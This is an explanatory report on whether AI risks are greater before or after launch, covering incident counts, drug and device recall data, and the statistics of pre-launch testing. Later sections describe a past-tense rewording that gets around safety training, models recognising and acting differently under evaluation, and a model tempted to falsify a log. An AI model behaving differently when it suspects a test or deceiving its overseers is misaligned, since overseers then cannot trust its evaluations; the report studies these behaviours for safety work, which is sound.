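# Whether the risks of AI systems are greater before or after launch, and how safety work is divided between the two

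## What launch means and which risks are being compared

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, usually test a system before launching it to the public. Before launch, the system may do damage during a test, an employee may misuse it, or a thief may copy it. After launch, many people use it in ways its developer did not plan for, and some of them mean harm. People who work on AI safety disagree about which period is riskier, and therefore about where a developer should spend its time and money.

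In this report, launch means the moment a system becomes generally available to users outside the developer. Pre-launch risk is the chance of harm before that moment, including harm from training, testing, internal use and theft. Post-deployment risk is the chance of harm once people outside the developer use the system. The two overlap slightly because developers often give a few outsiders access before launch.

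### The life of a model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer first trains the model, adjusting the weights whenever it makes a mistake on text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training (further rounds of training after the first long run) and to extra computing power at the time of use. So the same model may be able to do more a year later, with its weights unchanged, if someone gives it more time to work on a problem.

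Testing starts during training or soon after. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester sets. One evaluation might check whether a model can find flaws in software, and another might measure how often it gives dangerous medical advice. A model's failure rate is the share of conversations or tasks in which it shows the unwanted behavior.

The developer's own staff and automated agents often use the model before anyone else does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that this internal version can differ from the one the public gets. Researchers often work with a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. An internal research system, unlike a public chatbot, may also be able to run code on company servers.

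The developer may next release the model to a small, chosen group of outsiders, such as safety testers or early customers. This stage can be short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

At launch, the developer can either keep the model's weights on its own computers and let people send requests to the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. People can also run that model where nobody monitors them.

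After launch, a developer may retrain the model, change its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and each substantial change needs its own testing while the earlier version is still in use. The developer is probably also training a successor. So on any given day, a large company faces pre-launch risk from some versions and post-launch risk from others.

Finally there is withdrawal, called rollback if the developer restores an earlier version. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that taking a model offline stops outsiders from misusing it through the developer's service, but somebody could still steal the weights.

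### Where deployment begins

The literature has no single definition of "deployment", so this report uses "launch" to mean general availability. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". On a plain reading, that covers a coding agent that a developer's engineers rely on every day. The same agent would not count as deployed under the classification used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, which defines deployment as use "by end users rather than just by developers".

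Legislators have defined deployment differently. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, has the same definition. The New York law also requires large developers to describe separately how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

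The EU's AI Act has two terms for launch where the American laws have one. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a system or model on the EU market, while "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's "own use". The second definition suggests that the Act covers internal use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the inclusion of internal deployment "an open question".

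The table applies these definitions to one model at three moments before launch. The entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and "unclear" means the wording does not settle the case.

| Whose definition | Is it deployed when staff use it for daily work? | When outside experts evaluate it? | When a few chosen customers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
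| AI Incident Database | No | Unclear | Yes |
| New York State Senate | No | No | Yes |
| European Commission | Disputed | No, if a real-world test meets the Act's conditions | Yes |

If an internal agent deletes a company's records, one researcher could correctly count this as a post-deployment failure and another as a pre-deployment failure, depending on whether they treat internal use as deployment. Anyone comparing two sets of figures first has to check which definition each one uses.

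### Risk, harm and incidents

The definition of risk on the European Commission's page combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A rare disaster and a common nuisance can therefore carry similar risk.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the most detailed working definitions of harm and incidents. Harm includes physical injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to property or reputation, interference with civil liberties and damage to the environment. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played an important part in causing harm or near harm. The database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

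Near harm usually means harm that was prevented by something outside the system. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power before anyone is injured, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Atherton and McGregor also use a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". They normally exclude errors confined to testing.

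The legal categories have a higher threshold. Under the New York law, theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copies an unreleased model but has not yet used it, the risk to the public has risen, perhaps by a great deal, but there is no such incident to report. A record of incidents can therefore stay empty while the risk grows. This is more of a problem before launch, when theft and internal misuse are among the main worries.

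### When a failure happens

Every failure has at least three dates: when its cause arises, when someone discovers it, and when it does harm. People on both sides of the debate often confuse these dates.

In an invented example, a developer trains a chatbot in March on some exercises in which a faulty script has swapped pounds and kilograms. None of the developer's tests covers this conversion, and the chatbot launches on 1 June. On 9 June, a man asks it for his dog's weight in kilograms. The dog weighs 22 pounds, which is 10 kilograms, but the chatbot answers 48. He uses that figure to calculate a dose of medicine and gives the dog nearly five times the right amount. Other owners have similar accidents. On 1 July some of them discuss the accidents online, and the developer learns of the fault and fixes it.

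People can cite this case to argue for more safety work before launch, because the fault was there in March and one suitable test question would have prevented every poisoning. They can also cite it to argue for more work after launch, because no dog was harmed until people used the chatbot, and users noticed the fault after testers had missed it for months.

Both accounts are correct, since one goes by the date of the cause and the other by the dates of harm and discovery. Neither settles when stepping in would have taken the least effort. In March nobody knew which test question was missing, so the developer would also have needed tests for all the other faults that a script might introduce, which is more work than adding the one question seems in hindsight. Monitoring (measurement of a system while it is in use) could have shortened the 22 days between the first poisoning and the fix,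 but it could not have saved the first dog.

Official records differ over the dates as well. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event, or by the first harm in a longer episode, which here means 9 June. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If the poisonings had been grave enough to qualify, the 72 hours would have started on 1 July. The AI Incident Database's classification lists vulnerabilities "due to coding errors" as an example of pre-deployment risk, which would place the risk here in March. The database's totals, which put 958 of 988 classified incidents after deployment, depend on that classification.

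The dates can also come in a different order. When an evaluation works, it reveals a problem before any harm occurs. Sometimes the harm comes before launch. Axios reported that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

### What it would mean for one risk to outweigh the other

Three positions recur in the debate. The first is that most risk appears only once a system is in use, because no laboratory can reproduce what the public will do with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of this view: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

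On the second view, developers should rely mainly on testing at launch, much as carmakers rely on crash tests. METR found this emphasis in many developers' safety policies and thought it sensible if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

METR itself takes the third position, that the danger from theft, internal misuse or agents pursuing unintended goals starts before launch, so testing at launch is too late.

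Hardly anyone holds one of these views in pure form. OpenAI also reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and METR considers testing before launch likely necessary, though insufficient. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, so it matters what "outweigh" means. It might mean that one period has more harmful events or more total harm, or that the next hour of safety work would do more good in that period.

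The answers can differ, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 incidents a year among outside users, each costing $10,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone steals an unreleased model and does $5 billion of damage with it. (The damage might come long after the theft. It belongs to pre-launch risk because the theft happened before launch.)

Far more events happen after launch, with 1,000 incidents a year compared with one theft a century before it. But the expected harm is five times greater before launch. Multiplying how often each event happens by the loss it causes gives $50 million a year for the theft and $10 million a year for the incidents.

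Now suppose that one more hour of monitoring prevents, on average, a twentieth of an incident, which is worth $500. One more hour of security work lowers the yearly chance of theft by one in a hundred million, which is worth $50. The next hour should go to monitoring, even though theft is the larger risk. But if the developer has barely begun on security, an hour of security work might lower the chance by one in a million. That would be worth $5,000, so the next hour should go to security.

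The 1% chance of theft is the least certain number here. The developer can count the incidents it hears about among its users, but it has to guess at the chance of theft. If the true figure is 0.1%, the expected loss from theft falls to $5 million, and the period after launch has the greater total harm as well. Multiplying probability by loss also assumes that a $5 billion disaster is exactly as bad as 500,000 losses of $10,000. Someone who thinks the disaster is worse would give theft more weight.

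Much of the disagreement is about where the next hour of safety work should go, even when people state it as a claim about which risk is bigger. In January 2025, for instance, METR recommended earlier testing, better security, internal monitoring and more disclosure, partly because these were "much more neglected" than testing before launch. Neglect is weak evidence of a risk's size but better evidence of where extra work will help, because early work on a problem usually achieves more than later work. The advice therefore loses force as developers act on it.

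## Count when risks and harms occur

One way to compare the two periods is to count the risks and harms in each. Two large collections label their entries as before or after deployment. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have compiled risks that other authors describe, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of actual harm. Most entries in both fall after deployment, but this only partly reflects how dangerous each period is.

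### Risks that authors have described

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They began with 17,288 articles, read 91 in full and kept 43. By the end of 2025 they had added 31 more that experts recommended. They copied every category and subcategory of risk from these 74 documents, which gave them 1,725 entries. The entries range from broad categories such as "Privacy risks" to descriptions of one way a model might leak personal data.

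A researcher then labeled each entry for timing, based on the source document's description of the risk. Of the 1,480 entries with enough detail to label, 62% concerned risks after deployment, 13% concerned risks before it, and 25% concerned both periods or had no clear timing. The 2025 version of the repository, with 1,612 entries from 65 documents, had the same split.

Deliberate harm by people after deployment was the most common type of entry, at 18%, followed by unintended harm by AI systems after deployment, at 14%. No combination of cause and intent before deployment made up more than 3% of entries.

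These percentages partly reflect how finely authors divide the subject. If a document lists fraud, blackmail and plagiarism separately but has a single line about the theft of models, it adds three entries after deployment and one before, even if its authors think theft is the gravest of the four. A risk listed in several documents also appears in the repository several times. The gap is smaller if one counts documents instead of entries. Of the 74 documents, 69 describe at least one risk that occurs after deployment, and 46, still a majority, describe at least one that occurs before it.

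The selection of documents also affects the count. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that covered only one category of risk, so a paper entirely about the theft of model weights would not have qualified.

Slattery and colleagues do not treat the percentages as a ranking of danger. They had no data on how likely or severe each risk is, and they warn that too much attention to deployed systems "may blind us to threats from development itself". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, a 2026 proposal for auditing AI systems, describes the repository as a map of risks that does not show how to measure any of them.

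### Harm that people have reported

The AI Incident Database uses the same timing labels for events. Of the 988 incidents it has classified, 958 (97%) are labeled post-deployment, 22 (2%) are labeled pre-deployment, and 8 fit neither label. The full database contains more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

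A language model assigned these labels from the written reports, using a method that Simon Mylius developed. The MIT team runs a public tracker based on the same approach. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the repository's page *How is AI harming us?* mentions spot checks and no completed validation study. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Reviewers classified incidents separately, settled their disagreements, and used the agreed labels to compare the tracker's current model with seven others.

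Labeling mistakes could greatly change the pre-deployment count. If the language model had wrongly labeled 3% of the 958 post-deployment incidents, about 29 would move, and the pre-deployment count would rise from 22 to 51. The post-deployment share would still be 94%. The 97% figure is therefore fairly secure as a description of the reports, but the count of 22 is too uncertain to support an argument that depends on the exact number.

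| | Slattery and colleagues | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry is | A category of risk in a published document | A reported event involving harm or near harm |
| Entries with a timing label | 1,480 | 988 |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Both, or unclear | 25% | 1% |
| Who assigned the labels | Researchers | A language model |

Pre-deployment risks are thus about six times as common in what authors write as in what people report. The two counts are consistent with three explanations. Authors may worry about things that seldom happen, those things may happen without being reported outside the company, or they may be rare disasters that have not happened yet.

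### Why most entries fall after launch

Both collections count a company's internal use as pre-deployment, which should raise the pre-deployment total. But both also list the misuse of AI for harmful purposes as an example of a post-deployment risk. If a thief copied an unreleased model and used it to defraud pensioners, a language model classifying the news story would probably label the fraud post-deployment. Someone deciding how much to spend on security would want it counted as pre-deployment, because the developer's last chance to prevent it came before launch.

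The incident labels also seem to reflect when the harm occurred more than when its cause arose. The AI Incident Database has 219 incidents under discrimination and toxicity and 253 under lack of capability or robustness. Many of the faults behind these incidents presumably arose in training, for example because the data contained too few examples from some group of people. Under the database's definition, those faults would be pre-deployment, but only 22 incidents of any kind have that label.

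The amount of harm also depends on exposure, meaning how many people use a system and how often. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 employees each use an unreleased model once a day, and it does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. After launch, 20 million people use it once a day, and further safety work has reduced the rate to one session out of 100,000. On average, there would be one harmful session every five days before launch and 200 a day after it. Nearly all the harm would occur after launch, even though each session before launch was ten times as likely to cause harm.

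This makes the count misleading for some questions but not others. Someone who wants to reduce total harm should care about the 200 sessions a day, since more users mean more people hurt. But the totals don't show that the model became more dangerous at launch or that the earlier safety work had failed.

Exposure has also grown. The full database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia, a website with its own selection of AI incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Most people who make a fake video of a politician or a classmate need a released tool. The repository's analysis also found that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year occurred before deployment.

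Secrecy lowers the pre-deployment total further. The database relies on voluntary reports from the public and experts, who usually learn of an event because it affected someone outside the developer. If an unreleased model deletes an employee's files, the employee may tell only a manager. A few incidents during safety tests became public in 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, but outsiders cannot know how many others stayed private. The database's editors also normally exclude errors confined to testing.

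Developers would have to be hiding 936 incidents from before deployment for the two periods to have equal counts, or about 42 for every pre-deployment incident in the database. The true number would be higher, because many incidents after launch also go unreported. For example, the victim of a scam may never find out that the caller's voice was artificial. Secrecy probably makes the gap look wider than it is, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

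Neither percentage takes severity into account. A wrong answer from a customer service chatbot and a fatal crash each count as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a separate severity scale in Mylius's method, which researchers could use to give worse incidents more weight. That would improve the record of past harm but still leave out any disaster that has not yet happened.

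### One large loss against many small ones

A more extreme version of the earlier invented example shows how much this omission can matter. A launched system causes 1,000 harmful events a year at $100,000 each, or $100 million in all, while a 1% yearly chance of theft before launch threatens a loss of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year on average. In 99 years out of 100, anyone counting incidents would find 1,000 after launch and no theft before it. As before, the ranking depends on the chance of theft. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average yearly losses are equal. So two people can agree about every recorded incident and the size of the possible disaster, and still disagree about which period is riskier.

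A few years of experience would not settle the matter. Suppose ten developers each run this risk for five years without a disaster. The probability of that record is about 60% (0.99^50) if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 95% if it is 0.1%. Someone who at first thought the two figures equally likely should now assign a 61% probability to the lower one. Their average estimate of the yearly chance falls from 0.55% to about 0.45%, and the expected loss is still around $450 million, more than four times the loss from the ordinary incidents.

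The example is unfair because it allows a disaster only before launch. A system in public use might also cause a $100 billion loss, for instance by helping one of its millions of users carry out an attack. If the chance of that is also 1% a year, the expected loss after launch rises to $1.1 billion and the ranking reverses. Accounting for severity therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the risk is greater before or after launch. The answer depends on which disasters require public access and which can happen without it, and records of ordinary incidents contain little information about that.

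### What medicine's records add

Medicine has better records than AI, and its regulators demand more testing before a product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. If lax testing were the only reason problems appeared after launch, few should appear with drugs.

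Many drugs have safety problems that emerge after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, in a 2017 study in *JAMA*, followed the 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a safety event after approval (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events included three withdrawals from the market, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warning) and 59 other safety communications. The median time from approval to a first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker on the cancer news site ecancer.

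One reason is that trials can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably not include a case. Once a million people take the drug, it will have seriously harmed about 100 of them. The trials may still have been excellent, and may have kept far worse drugs off the market. Those drugs are not among the 222, so the 32% does not measure how much harm testing prevented.

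Some evidence suggests that the amount of testing matters. Downing's team found more safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on less complete evidence, and among drugs it approved close to a deadline. But these drugs may differ in other ways, such as how many of them treat serious illnesses.

Counts of drug safety events depend on definitions as much as counts of AI incidents do. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, more than twice Downing's figure. However, the 69% includes new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which 33 of the drugs received and Downing did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication.

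Medical devices that use AI are closer to the systems this report covers, and most face a much lighter check. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that they usually reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. The manufacturer does not have to test the device on patients first.

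Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to FDA recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 (6.3%) of the devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That figure probably overstates how early problems come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. It is also a share of recalls, and about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

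Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. This is the most direct evidence here that checking a product before launch reduces problems afterwards, but it is only a correlation, since a careful manufacturer might both run a trial and write better software.

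A newer study gives weaker support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8%, a median of 458 days after approval. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The link became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 39% higher recall rate, but the plausible range included no increase. The most common problem among recalled devices was use that departed from what the manufacturer expected, which a test on stored scans would be unlikely to reveal.

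About 6% of the devices had a recall and 32% of the drugs had a safety event, but these rates are too different in kind to show whether light testing works better than strict testing. A boxed warning is not equivalent to a recall, Downing's team followed the drugs for much longer, and a drug that circulates through the whole body can do harm in more ways than software that marks up an X-ray. Comparing the shares of AI incidents before and after deployment (2% and 97%) involves some of the same mistakes.

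Medicine is also an imperfect guide to AI. Medical researchers know how many products they are following, so they can calculate the share that fail. The AI Incident Database has no such total, so 362 incidents in a year could come from a few systems or from many. Drug and device makers must report certain problems to the FDA, while reports to the AI database are voluntary. AI developers can also change a chatbot overnight, while a pill's chemical composition stays the same after launch.

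The most important difference between medical products and AI systems is how much harm they could do before launch. All these medical studies begin when the FDA lets a product onto the market, so they exclude harm during development and cannot show whether more harm occurs before or after launch. They support the narrower conclusion that serious problems keep appearing after launch even when testing has been strict. Leaving out the earlier period may not matter much for drugs, since an experimental drug mostly endangers the volunteers in its trials. But an AI model that someone steals before launch could harm people anywhere.

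## Test before launch and work out what the tests can rule out

AI developers can test on a larger scale than drug companies because a computer can run thousands of conversations overnight. But a popular chatbot also has far more users than most drugs, and their conversations differ from the ones testers invent. Both problems limit which failures a developer can find before launch.

### The usual tests

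A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. Many capability tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers can use to compare models. If a model can't do something even with expert help, no user will be able to make it do so, no matter how many try. So a convincing negative result can rule out a whole route to harm.

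Test results that rule out a risk have become harder to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A negative result can also go out of date if someone later gives the model better tools or more computing power.

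In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers to find the worst thing the model will do, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how often users will run into it, and an unsuccessful attack proves even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or money, and that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use.

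Developers also keep prompts that made earlier models misbehave and try them on each new model to see whether old faults have returned. OpenAI publishes its results on a set of these called Challenging Prompts. Because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use, and the size of the gap varies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both rates for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The model produced forbidden sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant difficult prompts, compared with a rate of 0.11% in ordinary use. For forbidden graphic violence, the rates were 16.9% and 0.014%. Sexual content was therefore about eight times as common as violence in ordinary use, though the difficult prompts alone would have suggested that violence was more common.

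The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before launch do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It gives three causes. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. A model can also score well but behave badly in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm had similar benchmark scores to the originals but made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Finally, testers cannot anticipate everything. For example, researchers have got around safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

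### What a clean record rules out

Some of the gap comes from the number of tests alone. Suppose a model fails in an unknown share *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* conversations without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, because the model has to get through every conversation. If *p* is high, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so they look for the failure rate at which

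(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If users then have 100 million conversations a day with the model, a failure rate at that limit would mean 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower or even zero.

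A million clean trials would lower the limit to 300 failures a day. Lowering it to one a day would take 300 million, as many conversations as all the users have in three days. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

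The rule holds only if the person or program grading the trials recognizes every failure. If an automated grader notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The trials must also be independent and representative of real use. Asking one question 10,000 times gives a limit for that question only, and even a small change of wording can greatly change the failure rate.

A test can miss harmful behavior if it samples too few answers or tries only one wording of each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five small open-weight models given 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when each was sampled once, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times. Another model then reworded the requests without trying to trick the models being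 tested. For one question, about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4 was estimated to answer the original wording harmfully about once in a million tries, but the worst of 25 rewordings got a harmful answer 19% of the time. A tester could have asked the original question 10,000 times, seen no harmful answers, and learned almost nothing about how the model would respond when users worded it differently.

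### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. A tester who also knows how close the model came to failing can estimate the risk better. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test prompt's "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way, even if it has not yet done so. In a large set of prompts, most of the danger usually comes from the few with the highest probabilities, so the task is to predict how high those will be in a set much larger than the one tested.

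Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. They found that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and assume it stays the same as *n* grows further.

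Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers. The most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of getting one, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. Since 10^−1.78 is roughly 1.7%, the developer should expect 100,000 users' prompts to include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries.

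Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three would have given the developer only an upper limit, not a forecast.

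A harmful answer can also become likely over many prompts, even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

Estimating such small probabilities by sampling the model directly takes a very large number of samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by measuring how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues found a way to count harmful answers in general. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered copy gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one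 ten-thousandth of a failure. In their tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have for the leading commercial models.

Both techniques still assume that test prompts resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and that ordinary users may use a more capable one in new settings, changes that a forecast based on last year's prompts would miss.

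### Unrealistic tests and models that recognize them

Benchmarks for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) are especially unlike real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them. Only five ran the agent in a live system or a full software environment, and 26 gave it only restricted tools. An agent that behaves well with three harmless tools might be safe, or it might have had no chance to do damage. None of the 40 measured how safety changes over a long interaction, and nobody had checked their results against records of real incidents.

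An unrealistic test can also change a model's behavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may behave better than usual, as a driver does near a police car, or worse, because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. Adding more test conversations does not help, since they all share the same flaw.

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could identify which transcripts came from tests and which from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model in the study did better than its older ones. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones, so current scores are probably higher.

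Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and both are different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of several kinds of awareness they measure. The evidence on behavior is mixed:

- Models that spontaneously mention a test in their reasoning tend to refuse more and get inflated safety scores, according to research that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarizes. Experiments that alter a model's internal sense of being in a test also change how readily it complies with harmful requests.
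- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open models, in which the effect on answers was small at most.
- In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But its suspicion did not always help. In one case a model reasoned that the test might want it to refuse, and then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

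The *SayDo* difference might not be an effect of awareness, because a blatant hazard probably looks more like a test and is also easier to refuse. If awareness does explain the difference, a test that the model always recognized would have missed more than a third of the unsafe behavior.

Reading a model's reasoning is also an imperfect way to detect the problem. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, while the company was training its o3 model to be more capable and before any safety training, the share of alignment test samples in which the model explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, later training cut reasoning about tests and oversight from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model was behaving better for good reasons or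 had merely stopped mentioning what it was thinking about.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to deal with unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness together, by giving an unreleased model real conversations that people had with its predecessor. This is deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and removes information that could identify the user.
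2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer fixes a grading method for each kind of misbehavior, old or new, and counts how often it occurs. The count is the forecast.
5. After launch, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

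The last step is unusual because a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong, while an ordinary benchmark score is not a prediction of anything specific.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and left out business customers and chats with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use. An AI grader labeled each reply.

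The forecasts were often good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

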